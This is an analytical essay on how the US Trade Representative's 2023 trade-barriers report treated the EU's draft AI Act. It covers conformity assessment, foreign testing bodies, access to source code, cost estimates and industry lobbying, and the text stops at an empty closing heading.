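# The US Trade Representative's 2023 trade-barriers report and the EU's draft AI Act

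## How the US trade-barriers report is made, and what the draft AI Act proposed

The National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers is a yearly inventory of foreign laws and practices that hinder American exports, investment and electronic commerce. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) compiles it. USTR is the agency in the Executive Office of the President that develops and negotiates US trade policy. The edition of 31 March 2023 has a chapter on the European Union, which lists the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act in three places, although the Act was still a draft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

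The draft AI Act followed the structure of European product-safety law. It would ban a few uses of AI and require makers of "high-risk" systems to show that the systems met set requirements before selling them in the EU. In *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Madiega (2023) described the draft as the first attempt to enact a "horizontal" regulation of AI, meaning one law for all sectors. The checks would apply to American companies selling in Europe as well as to European ones, so the draft fell within the scope of a US trade report.

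### The trade-barriers report as a procedure

Section 181 of the Trade Act of 1974, which Congress added in 1984, requires USTR to identify the most significant foreign trade barriers and estimate their effect on US commerce in an annual report. The report is due by 31 March each year, as the news service RegFollower noted of a later edition, and goes to the President, the Senate Finance Committee and the responsible House committees. According to USTR's press release (USTR 2023), the 2023 edition covers more than 64 markets, which account for 99 percent of US trade in goods and 66 percent of US trade in services.

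USTR gathers much of the report's information from other government departments, US embassies, and the trade advisory committees, which are panels of business, labour and other representatives that advise the government on trade policy. It also publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which anyone may answer. Companies and trade associations do, and USTR calls them "stakeholders" when it passes on their views in the report. In the notice for the following year's edition, *Significant Foreign Trade Barriers for the 2024 National Trade Estimate Report* (2023), USTR asked commenters to particularly emphasise practices that may violate US trade agreements, and invited new or updated information on the barriers already in the 2023 edition. Each year's text is thus a natural starting point for the next, and an entry can stay in the report for several years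 with small changes.

USTR sorts the barriers into 14 categories: import policies, technical barriers to trade, sanitary and phytosanitary measures (rules on food, animal and plant health), government procurement, intellectual property, services, digital trade and electronic commerce, investment, subsidies, competition, state-owned enterprises, labour, environment, and other barriers. A technical barrier to trade is a product rule, standard or testing procedure that hinders imports, and World Trade Organization rules govern such measures. A single law can appear under more than one category.

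According to its foreword, the 2023 edition covers significant barriers whether or not they are consistent with international trade rules, so a listing is not a finding that a foreign government has broken a rule. An ordinary tariff within the limits a country has agreed to is lawful but can still appear. In the press release, USTR similarly called technical rules "a legitimate form of regulation" that governments can in some cases use to restrict trade unnecessarily.

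A listing also sets no tariff, opens no dispute and starts no deadline for the foreign government. It works indirectly, by showing Congress and the public what USTR regards as an obstacle, giving American negotiators a list to work from, and supporting enforcement if the US government later chooses it. Enforcement follows separate procedures. Under section 301 of the Trade Act, the US can investigate a foreign practice and retaliate, for example with tariffs. USTR reports its enforcement priorities to Congress separately, under section 310 of the same law, in its *2023 Trade Enforcement Priorities Report* (2023).

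The 2023 report covered the draft AI Act, but USTR's press release announcing the report did not mention AI. The release cited the EU twice as an example, for restrictive data policies and for crop-protection rules that USTR called "non-science-based". The release lists only examples, so the omission is weak evidence that the draft was a low priority for USTR.

USTR also concedes in the foreword that the effects of non-tariff measures are hard to estimate. An economist can use a tariff's rate to work out roughly how much trade it prevents. A testing requirement has no rate, so the economist would need to know how much it adds to costs and how buyers and sellers would behave without it. Stakeholders sometimes supply their own estimates, which the report may include, but USTR warns that this does not mean the US government endorses them. The effects of the draft AI Act were even harder to estimate,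 because in March 2023 it had not yet applied to any sales.

### Risk tiers, duties and reach

The European Commission (2021) drafted the AI Act as a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state, without national legislation. The Commission wanted a single set of rules because some member states were already considering national AI rules, and 27 different sets would have split the EU's internal market.

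Under the draft AI Act, a company's obligations depended on the use of its system. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the articles, lists three levels of risk: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. The web page that announced the draft, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), presents the same scheme as four levels by dividing the lowest into "limited" and "minimal".

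- **Unacceptable risk.** The draft banned systems that manipulate people subliminally, or exploit the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It banned social scoring by public authorities where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantage. It also banned police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for searches for victims, imminent threats and suspects of serious crimes.
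- **High risk.** One group consisted of AI in products that already needed an outside safety check, such as certain machinery, toys and medical devices. The other was a list in Annex III of uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The Commission could add uses within those areas later.
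- **Limited risk.** A chatbot had to make clear that it was a machine, and anyone publishing a deep fake had to label it.
- **Minimal risk.** Everything else remained free of new duties, though the Commission encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

Nearly all the obligations applied to high-risk systems, and most of those fell on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider had to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The training data had to be relevant, representative, complete and free of errors. The provider also had to write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, supply instructions for use, and design the system so that a person could oversee and stop it. The system had to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. After the sale, the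 provider had to keep monitoring performance and report serious incidents within 15 days.

The draft Act proposed fines of up to €30 million or 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for banned practices and breaches of the data requirements. Most other breaches carried fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent.

The European Commission's draft applied to any provider that sold an AI system or put one into service in the EU, wherever the provider was established. It also applied to providers and users outside the EU if the system's output was used inside it. The recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give the example of a company in the EU that contracts work to a firm abroad, which runs a high-risk system on its own machines and sends only the result back to Europe. Without the rule on outputs, a company could have escaped the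 law by moving its computing elsewhere.

One duty applied only to foreign firms. If a provider outside the EU had no identifiable importer, it had to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU, who would keep the documentation and answer the authorities. The European Commission proposed this so that someone within reach of European regulators could always account for the system.

The Commission wrote its proposal with trade law in mind. In the recitals, it describes the rules as non-discriminatory towards providers from third countries and in line with the EU's trade commitments. It also states that, for the high-risk requirements, "no other less trade restrictive measures are reasonably available", which is close to the language of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers. A trading partner was free to dispute that claim.

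### The routes to the European market

The draft required providers to complete a conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements, before selling a high-risk system. Article 43 specified who would do the assessment.

Under the draft, the provider would check its own compliance for most of the uses in Annex III, without an outside organisation. In this "internal control" procedure, it would examine its quality-management system, compare its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that its design process for the AI system matched the documentation. It would then sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking, which shows that a product may circulate freely in the EU.

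The other procedure used a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess conformity. The provider applied to a notified body of its choice, which assessed the provider's quality-management system and technical documentation. If satisfied, the body issued a certificate valid for up to five years, which it could suspend or withdraw. Among the stand-alone uses in Annex III, the draft reserved this procedure for biometric identification. AI in products such as medical devices went through the assessment that existing product law required, with the new AI requirements added.

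The draft relied heavily on self-assessment because the Commission thought that professional certifiers knew product safety far better than the risks of stand-alone software, and that notified bodies would need time to build up capacity. The Commission also reported that, of the respondents to its 2020 consultation who gave a view on enforcement, more than half favoured combining self-assessment beforehand with official enforcement afterwards. Business associations were especially supportive. The arrangement was provisional, since Article 43 empowered the Commission to move the other Annex III uses to the notified-body procedure later without proposing a new law.

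Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request, could ease either procedure. If a provider followed one, its system was presumed to meet the requirements the standard covered. The provider could use other technical solutions, but then it had to prove compliance without that presumption. If no standards existed, or the Commission found them insufficient, the Commission could adopt its own "common specifications" with the same legal effect. A provider that did not follow those had to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

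For biometric identification, standards also determined which assessment procedures a provider could use. A provider that had applied harmonised standards or common specifications could either assess its own system or go to a notified body. If it had applied the standards only in part, or if neither standards nor specifications existed, it had to use a notified body. This is hard to reconcile with recital 64, where the European Commission wrote that remote biometric identification should be the only exception to self-assessment. But recitals guide the interpretation of a law's rules, which are in its articles, and Article 43 allowed self-assessment.

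Two American firms show how this would have worked.

One firm sells software that ranks job applications. Annex III lists recruitment under employment, so the system is high-risk. The firm brings its data, documentation, logging and human oversight into line with the requirements, then assesses its own conformity through internal control, which it can do in the United States. Before selling the system, it signs the declaration, affixes the CE marking, appoints a representative in the EU if it has no importer, and enters the system in a public EU database. It needs no certificate from a European laboratory. If there are no harmonised standards, the procedure is the same but the work is harder, because the firm has to decide for itself what "representative" data or "appropriate" accuracy means. It must repeat the assessment whenever it substantially modifies the system. If the system continues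 to learn after the sale, changes that the firm planned and assessed from the start do not count as substantial modifications.

The other firm sells remote face recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a database, to the operator of a stadium. Biometric identification is also in Annex III, so the same requirements apply, and two people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If a full set of standards exists and the firm has applied them, it may check itself, as the recruitment firm does. Otherwise it must go to a notified body and wait for a certificate. In the law's first years, before the standards organisations had finished their work, the firm was more likely to need a notified body, unless the Commission filled the gap with common specifications. If the firm sold to the police instead, the authority that supervises the market would take the place of the notified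 body, and the ban on real-time identification in public places would rule out most live uses.

The face-recognition firm could use an American laboratory only within limits. An organisation that wanted to become a notified body had to apply to the authority of the member state where it was established, which excluded a laboratory established only in the United States. Under Article 39, however, a body established under the law of a third country "may be authorised" to do the work of a notified body if the EU had concluded an agreement with that country. Without an agreement, an American laboratory could still work as a subcontractor to a notified body, which would issue the certificate. Article 34 allowed notified bodies to give specific tasks to subcontractors or subsidiaries "wherever these are established", provided that the subcontractor met the same requirements, the client agreed and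 the notified body took full responsibility.

### Source code and confidentiality

The recruitment firm would still be open to scrutiny after assessing its own system. Article 64 of the draft would have given market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products already on sale, full access to the data a provider had used to train, validate and test its system, including by remote connection.

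The draft set a higher threshold for access to source code, the human-readable text of a program. An authority could obtain it only on a reasoned request and only where necessary to assess whether a high-risk system met the requirements. The draft contained no general duty to hand over code as a condition of sale. Article 64 did not oblige the authority to try other means of inspection first or specify where or how officials would examine the code. The European Commission acknowledged in its memorandum that notified bodies could also need the code, so the face-recognition firm might receive a request before it had sold anything.

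As a safeguard, Article 70 required national authorities and notified bodies to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, expressly including source code. The exceptions were those in the EU's trade-secrets directive, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. A separate article bound the staff of notified bodies to professional secrecy. Authorities could share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guaranteed adequate confidentiality. A company's confidence in these protections would depend on how far it trusted 27 national authorities to keep its information secret.

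### The state of the law on 31 March 2023

The Commission proposes EU laws but does not adopt them. Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, were to decide on the AI Act as equals (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). Each first settles its own position on the Commission's text. The two then negotiate a common version, with the Commission's help, in meetings called trilogues.

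The presidency of the Council of the European Union circulated a partial compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), in November 2021, and the ministers adopted the Council's full position in December 2022. Parliament did not vote until June 2023. The negotiations that followed were still under way that autumn, when the Future of Privacy Forum published *Conformity Assessments Under the Proposed EU AI Act* (2023), a guide for companies preparing to comply.

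When USTR published its report on 31 March 2023, the Commission's proposal was almost two years old and the Council's position almost four months old. Parliament had not voted and the final negotiations had not begun, so every provision on conformity assessment, standards and source code could still change.

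## What the 2023 report says about the AI Act, and whether the complaints hold

USTR discussed the draft AI Act under technical barriers to trade (page 153 of the 2023 edition), intellectual property (page 167) and digital trade (page 174). The first two passages contain complaints, while the last mostly describes the draft. In these passages USTR mostly gave the US government's own views and seldom relayed what companies had told it, so the complaints carry more official weight than remarks attributed to stakeholders would.

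### The three passages

Under technical barriers, USTR writes that the US is monitoring the Act and wants the EU to treat foreign products "no less favorably" than European ones. It objects that organisations outside the EU cannot test products against EU rules. It also worries about the effect on smaller companies and asks the EU to clarify how the Act fits with its other laws. USTR adds that the US raised its concerns throughout 2022.

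The passage follows a much broader attack on European standards and testing on pages 152 and 153. USTR has complained for years that the EU favours standards from European organisations over international standards that American manufacturers use, and that only bodies established in the EU can normally become notified bodies. Those complaints began with ordinary goods and carried over to AI almost unchanged because the Commission built the AI Act on the same product-safety model. The objection about testing is therefore mainly to how the EU regulates products in general.

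In the intellectual-property passage, USTR complains that drafts of the Act require companies to disclose source code without "strong, consistent, and transparent protection schemes". American diplomats had used the same phrase five months earlier in the U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022). A non-paper is an informal diplomatic document that sets out a position for discussion. This one commented on a revised draft from the Czech presidency of the Council and recommended such schemes for source code and trade secrets held by European authorities.

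Under digital trade, USTR mostly describes the draft and its risk-based approach neutrally. It says the rules "may impact" US exports, which is hard to dispute, since the draft covered any provider selling in the EU. USTR does not say which exports, by how much, or whether the effect would be worse for American firms than for European competitors.

### What changed from the 2022 edition

*Trade Barriers Highlighted in Annual Report* (2023), from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, called the US Trade Representative's 2023 report as a whole "little changed" from the year before, but the AI Act entry was an exception.

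The 2022 edition covered the draft Act on pages 188–189 and 219–220. USTR listed the uses that the Commission classed as high-risk and explained when the EU would accept results from foreign test bodies. It also reported that "U.S. stakeholders" feared bottlenecks in approvals.

USTR dropped all of this in 2023. It no longer listed the high-risk uses, so readers could not see how much of the AI market the checks would reach. It left out the explanation about foreign test results, which makes its objection to the testing rule look more absolute than the draft justified. It also cut the remark about bottlenecks, although the US government had by then raised that concern itself, warning in the non-paper that goods and services would be delayed if notified bodies did not have enough time to prepare.

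The main addition was the complaint about source code, which put the Act under intellectual property for the first time. USTR also objected to the rule on testing bodies in the government's name, whereas in 2022 it had explained the rule and reported other people's fears about approvals. These changes made the entry more useful as a list of American demands but less informative about the draft.

### How many systems needed an outside check

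The complaint about testing bodies matters only for systems that had to be assessed by one. The European Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk. It left seven of the eight areas in Annex III to self-assessment, and the eighth, biometric identification, needed a notified body only where standards were missing or not fully applied. An American company selling recruitment or credit-scoring software could assess its own product, so the location of European testing bodies did not affect it.

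Among regulated products, by contrast, a medical device with a high-risk AI component already needed approval from a notified body, and the added AI requirements would make that approval take longer. The notified body also had to show that it had the staff and expertise to assess AI.

The draft could also require an outside assessment for products that had previously avoided one. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied every relevant harmonised standard. Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer could keep that option only if it had also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the AI requirements. In March 2023 no harmonised standards for the Act existed. If the Act had taken effect before they were ready, and the Commission had adopted no common specifications, the manufacturer would have had to wait for a notified body's assessment.

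The worry about the queue was reasonable. In the same month as USTR's report, the EU postponed deadlines in its medical-device law, largely because notified bodies could not certify devices in time. The bottleneck argument from 2022 was therefore probably the best practical point that American companies had, but USTR left it out of its 2023 report.

The Council's text of December 2022 reduced the problem but did not remove it. It kept self-assessment for the same seven areas and lengthened the period between the Act's entry into force and its general application from two years to three, which gave standards bodies and notified bodies more time. *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) reported that the Council limited the definition of AI to systems developed through machine learning and through logic- and knowledge-based approaches. A filter also excluded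 systems in Annex III from the high-risk category if their output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Fewer systems would therefore be high-risk, but the filter did not apply to medical devices, which came under a different part of the law.

### Where the product comes from and where the tester sits

USTR puts two ideas side by side that need separating: equal treatment of foreign products, and access for foreign testing bodies.

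The draft made almost no formal distinction between European and foreign products. A French and an American maker of recruitment software had to meet the same requirements, use the same internal procedure and face the same fines. The one formal difference was that a foreign provider without an importer had to appoint an authorised representative. This costs money, and the burden would be greatest for a small company with few European customers.

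BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of European business associations, welcomed the Council's work on the definition of AI and the classification of high-risk systems, but was still "gravely troubled" that the Act would limit the uptake of AI in Europe. This suggests that European industry expected to carry a good part of the Act's burden, though it does not prove that the burden would be equal.

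USTR could have made a stronger case than it did that the draft would favour European firms in practice, even if it treated all firms alike on paper. Article 10 required training data to take into account the geographical and behavioural setting in which a system would be used, as far as the system's purpose required. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data from that setting was presumed to meet this requirement. A company with years of European customers would already have such data, while an American newcomer would have to collect or buy it. The Commission had a reasonable motive, since a system that works well on American job applicants may work badly on Polish ones. Even so, complying would probably have cost foreign newcomers more than companies already established in Europe.

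In the non-paper, the U.S. Government also objected that the revised Council draft made strengthening the EU's "digital sovereignty" a goal of standardisation requests and mentioned only "European stakeholders" in the development of standards. It asked the EU to allow joint standards, or at least references to standards from American organisations. If European committees wrote technical rules around European products, the same legal duties would be harder for Americans to meet. This was only a risk in 2023, because the committees had not finished any standards that could be examined for bias.

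The draft did discriminate between testing bodies, but by location rather than ownership. UL, an American testing company, already had a Danish subsidiary that worked as a notified body under other EU product laws. A German-owned laboratory in Texas would have been excluded along with the American-owned ones there. The rule was the same wherever a product was made, so a German manufacturer could not have used the Texan laboratory's certificate either.

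USTR's statement that non-EU bodies cannot test to EU rules is also too broad. An American laboratory could run the tests as a subcontractor, but it could not sign the certificate without an agreement between the EU and the US.

That still left American laboratories at a disadvantage. A subcontractor depends on a European firm for its work, and that firm may be a competitor. An American manufacturer would have to pay for the notified body's review as well as for the tests. The route through an agreement was also closed in practice. The US and the EU have had a mutual recognition agreement since 1998, under which each side accepts some of the other's test bodies, but it covers only a few sectors, such as telecommunications equipment, and not AI. The Commission could reply that it needs to supervise the organisations whose certificates give products access to the EU market. An EU member state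 can inspect a notified body and withdraw its status, but it has no such power over a laboratory in Texas unless the American government cooperates.

World Trade Organization rules reflect the same distinction. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges members to give foreign products treatment "no less favourable" than domestic ones, but members are only "encouraged" to let foreign testing bodies take part on equal terms. USTR's phrase therefore has strong legal backing on products, where the draft was mostly even-handed, but weak backing on testing bodies, where the draft excluded foreign ones. The Council left the rule on foreign bodies largely as it was, so the American complaint on this point was no stronger or weaker than before.

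### Smaller companies and overlapping laws

Compliance costs fall harder on a small company, because it has fewer sales to spread them over. The measures to reduce this burden applied to small firms whether or not they were European. Article 55 of the draft required lower conformity-assessment fees for small providers, in proportion to their size and market, and Article 17 allowed smaller organisations a simpler quality-management system. In December 2022 the Council went further and exempted most of the smallest firms from the quality-management duty.

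Even with discounted fees, compliance would not be cheap for a small company. Self-assessed uses involved no notified body, so there was no fee to discount, and most of the company's spending would go to engineers and lawyers, which the discount did not cover. USTR had a fair point about small firms in general, but it gave no reason why American ones would fare worse, apart from any disadvantage that follows from the testing rule.

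The request to clarify how the Act would fit with other laws was more modest and better founded. In the non-paper, the U.S. Government asked how the Act would relate to the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's main privacy law) and the Medical Device Regulation. The draft addressed part of this question for products. A maker of an AI medical device would prepare one set of technical documentation, go through one assessment and sign one declaration of conformity covering both the Act and the Medical Device Regulation.

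Privacy law posed a harder problem. Article 10 of the draft allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A company would have to decide what was "strictly necessary", and a data-protection authority might later disagree. European companies faced the same uncertainty, so the complaint was more about the quality of the law than about discrimination against American companies.

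### When officials could see source code

The complaint about source code contains two claims: that the drafts required disclosure, and that they did not protect the code well enough afterwards.

The first claim is true only conditionally, since the Commission's draft required a reasoned request and a need to check compliance. Most providers would never receive such a request. The power was also not wholly new. Since July 2021, the EU's general regulation on market surveillance had allowed authorities to demand access to software embedded in a product when they needed it to check that the product complied with EU law.

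The Council then tightened the conditions. In a compromise text from earlier in 2022, the Council of the European Union (2022) had set out to clarify how far authorities should have access to data and, in particular, to source code. By December, Article 63(9) of its text allowed access only if the code was necessary for assessing conformity and the authority had either exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. Article 74 of the adopted law keeps both conditions.

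American officials knew about this change well before USTR published its report. In October 2022 the U.S. Government discussed the "cumulative conditions" in the non-paper. It asked the EU to define "necessary", to say who would decide, and to let the code's owner join the discussion and object or appeal. These requests were precise and sensible. The sentence in the 2023 report is much blunter and doesn't indicate that the Council had made access to source code a last resort.

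The drafts did protect source code. Article 70 of the Commission's draft required authorities and notified bodies to keep it confidential. The Council extended this duty to everyone involved in applying the Act and required them to take technical and organisational measures to meet it. The general market surveillance regulation, which the draft applied to AI, also entitled companies to reasons for any decision against them, information about remedies and, normally, a hearing.

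USTR's concern, however, was whether protection would be "strong, consistent, and transparent", and it was right to doubt the consistency. Twenty-seven countries would apply Article 70, each with its own authorities and security practices. The draft did not say who could copy the code, or require authorities to return or destroy it when they had finished, even though the Americans had asked for this in the non-paper. One careless authority would be enough to expose a company's trade secret, and a later fine would not make it secret again.

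The United States' own trade policy weakens the complaint. The US agreement with Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars governments from demanding source code as a condition for selling software. But it expressly allows a regulator to require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A reasoned request from a market surveillance authority under the AI Act fits that exception well. A request from a notified body fits less well, because it could come from a private organisation before the product was on sale. USTR could have drawn its best legal analogy from the maker of a face-recognition system, which might have to show its code to obtain a certificate, but it did not distinguish between the two kinds of request.

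The EU was in an awkward position too, because it asks other countries for similar limits. Irion (2021), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, concluded that source-code clauses in trade law restrict the EU's right to regulate AI in several important ways. Internal Commission documents that Irion later obtained through a freedom-of-information request show that the Commission had restricted authorities' and outside auditors' access to source code in the Act because of a digital trade agreement, according to the news report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*. The EU has continued to seek such clauses since. Its trade agreement with India broadly prohibits demands for source code, with narrow exceptions, according to Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*.

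USTR could fairly say that the EU should follow at home the principle it promotes abroad. But the Commission documents suggest that the EU had already made concessions on that principle, and Irion was concerned that trade rules left regulators with too little access to AI systems. By March 2023, the remaining US objection concerned how 27 authorities would handle the code in practice, and the 2023 passage hardly explains it.

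### What USTR did not argue

USTR did not estimate what the Act would cost American companies or how much trade it would prevent. It also did not object to the risk tiers themselves. The US had little reason to, since it had endorsed the same general method in a joint roadmap from the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council (2022), a forum the two sides had set up in 2021. The roadmap describes both parties as pursuing risk-based approaches but notes that they might differ on how to regulate.

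The two sides disagreed about how to apply the method. In the non-paper, the U.S. Government asked for each system to be assessed more individually, taking account of threats, vulnerabilities, and the likelihood and size of any harm. It also suggested letting companies appeal if they thought the EU had wrongly classed their systems as high-risk. USTR included neither proposal in the 2023 passages.

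It is more surprising that USTR did not mention general-purpose AI, meaning systems, such as large language models, that customers can adapt to many different uses. *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* (Digital Policy Alert) records that the Council had added a new part to the Act, Title IA, to deal with these systems. American companies led the field, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the report. In the non-paper, the US government had called the proposed duties "very burdensome", and in some cases impossible, because a developer may not know how its customers use the model. It had also objected to provisions that might force developers to share trade secrets with other companies. General-purpose AI has since become central to the dispute over source code as well. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*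 (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports on draft enforcement rules that would let the Commission inspect such models, including their code.

USTR also did not allege that the Act would break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules or any other trade agreement. The phrase "no less favorably" is close to the language of WTO rules, but USTR used it to describe the treatment it wanted from a law the EU was still writing.

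## Where the complaints came from, and what the final law did with them

USTR collected outside comments for the 2023 edition in October 2022, under docket USTR-2022-0013. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, submitted comments. CCIA (2025) later called such filings "one of the primary bases" for USTR's choice of which barriers to include. CCIA has an interest in presenting its filings as influential, but the claim is plausible given how USTR compiles the report.

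For the AI Act, however, the filing explains very little. CCIA (2022) submitted it on 28 October 2022. A summary, CCIA's *Key Threats to Digital Trade 2022* (2022), lists 40 digital trade barriers in the EU, 19 enacted and 21 in development. Most of its five pages are about data rules, cloud certification, network fees and the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms. The AI Act appears once, as an example under "Other", with no argument against it. CCIA's press statement on the day of the filing (2022) did not mention the Act. USTR could not have taken its sentences on testing bodies or source code from either document. When USTR's report came out, CCIA (2023) welcomed it and highlighted data flows, cloud certification and network fees.

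Companies could also complain to the Commerce Department. In August 2022, its International Trade Administration issued a *Request for Comments on Artificial Intelligence Export Competitiveness*, which invited views on foreign AI rules that might affect US exports. In its reply, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), the largest American business federation, warned that many members of the European Parliament wanted to "dramatically expand" the Act's list of high-risk uses. USTR did not include that warning in its 2023 report.

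### The dispute over costs

The Center for Data Innovation (2022), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, also replied to the Commerce Department. A year earlier it had published the most widely quoted estimate of the Act's cost, €31 billion over five years, and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. It calculated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system and lose 40 percent of its profit.

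The European Commission estimated far lower costs. For an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, it expected the supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together, these come to between 5 and 9 percent of the system's cost.

Both sides drew on the same study, which the Commission had ordered from outside researchers. The researchers estimated that a new quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. The highest set-up cost plus one year of maintenance comes to about €400,000, the think tank's figure. The Commission left this cost out of its average because it reasoned that many suppliers already have such a system.

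Researchers from the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, who had worked on the study, objected to the €31 billion estimate. They said the think tank that produced it had used the study's highest overhead, 17 percent, which fits only a company with none of the required processes in place. They said it had also applied that overhead far beyond high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be a small minority of AI systems.

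The criticism is convincing for the economy-wide total but much less so for a single small firm. A start-up with no quality-management system would have to build one, and the Commission's average is a poor guide to what that start-up would pay. USTR used neither set of figures in 2023. They would not have helped it much, because they measured the burden on everyone selling AI in Europe and did not show whether American firms would pay more than European ones.

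### The letters of March 2023

Business groups became more vocal shortly before the report. On 8 March 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and seven other associations wrote to the White House and listed provisions of the AI Act among "discriminatory measures" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023).

The Chamber set out its objections in more detail on 21 March, ten days before USTR published. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) addressed this letter to the five heads of the Trade and Technology Council, including Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative. It made four complaints:

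- The bans were too broad. The Chamber particularly disliked a proposal in the European Parliament to forbid private companies from using biometric identification.
- High-risk duties for all general-purpose AI could deprive Europeans of useful low-risk systems.
- The EU should not use the Act to ban exports of AI. Export controls belonged in general legislation, after international coordination.
- Regulators' access to source code and private datasets would expose companies to cyberattacks and industrial espionage.

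Only the last complaint has a counterpart in USTR's report. On that issue, the Chamber wanted the EU to remove the access provisions and have regulators test what systems do, while USTR asked only for better protection of the code. USTR's wording also matches the government's paper of October 2022, so the Chamber's letter was not the source.

The Chamber also did not ask the EU to admit foreign testing bodies. USTR's objection on that point almost certainly came from its own older complaints about European product testing.

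The charge of discrimination was made again in October 2023, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and other associations told President Biden that the Act would "selectively apply different rules to American, European and Chinese AI models". No draft set rules by nationality, but EU negotiators were then discussing stricter duties for the most capable models, and most of the companies that built those models were American.

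### Complaints at the World Trade Organization

The US government commented on the draft Act through the World Trade Organization. The EU had notified the WTO of the draft on 11 November 2021, which allowed other members to comment. Members must give this notice for technical rules that may significantly affect trade and do not follow an international standard.

The formal complaint, known as a specific trade concern, came from China. According to da Fonseca Azevedo's *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (2024), China asked the EU in March 2022 to narrow the draft's definition of AI and to remove the authorities' access to source code. The EU answered that its definition built on that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. It also said that the draft's conditions for access to source code balanced safety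 against intellectual property in line with the EU's international commitments. In November 2022 and during 2023, China also objected to conformity assessment and the size of the fines.

The EU had publicly defended its source-code rule a year before USTR's report, against China, which wanted the rule removed entirely. The American position was milder.

World Trade Organization rules also help to explain why Washington cared so much about standards. Under those rules, a technical rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues certain aims, such as safety, and follows a relevant international standard. The American National Standards Institute chairs the main international committee on AI standards, according to da Fonseca Azevedo. If the EU had relied on that committee's work, American companies would have had a say in the detail of the Act's requirements.

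### The unofficial paper of October 2022

The closest match to the 2023 report is the US non-paper. Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) reported that American officials had sent it to selected officials in some EU capitals and at the European Commission. The non-paper followed much of the thinking and wording of feedback that EU lawmakers had received in March 2022. A spokesperson for the US Mission to the EU declined to comment.

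The U.S. Government wanted a narrower definition of AI. It argued that the draft still covered "hand-crafted rules-based systems", ordinary software in which a programmer has written every rule. It offered a definition from US federal rules as a model, saying it captured the spirit of the OECD definition in more specific terms.

It asked the EU to separate the duties of a general-purpose AI system's original developer from those of companies that build high-risk products on the system. It argued that the developer's duties should depend on how much control the developer has over later uses. It also suggested that risk assessments under standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American agency, should also count as compliance, at least where governments were cooperating.

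Some requests would have protected the government's own work. The draft exempted foreign public authorities only when they cooperated with Europe under a formal agreement on law enforcement. The U.S. Government warned that under this rule many of its agencies would stop sharing information in high-risk areas such as border control. It also wanted police to be able to use biometric identification against a "credible" threat, whereas the draft required a "specific" one. The European Parliament, by contrast, was pressing for a total ban on biometric surveillance, as CEPA's *US and Europe Look Set to Clash Over Artificial Intelligence* noted.

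USTR's report included only the paper's points on the protection of source code, the burden on small companies and the relation to other EU laws. It left out the requests that would have changed the Act most, which were made only through diplomatic channels.

Industry was making several of the same requests at the time. In September 2022 ten associations, including the software companies' lobby BSA, published *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022), which urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out. That month OpenAI told European officials that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to a June 2023 report in Time magazine. In November the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU published *AI Act updated position* (2022), which supported a definition closer to the OECD's. The government and the companies agreed, but the dates don't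 show who persuaded whom.

Mozilla, the American organisation that makes the Firefox browser, disagreed with them. Mozilla (2022) pointed out that under the Commission's original draft, anyone who adapted a general-purpose system to a specific purpose would take on all the provider's responsibilities. Many of these would be small firms that knew little about how the underlying model was trained, so relieving the developer of responsibility would leave them with duties they might be unable to meet.

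### The Trade and Technology Council

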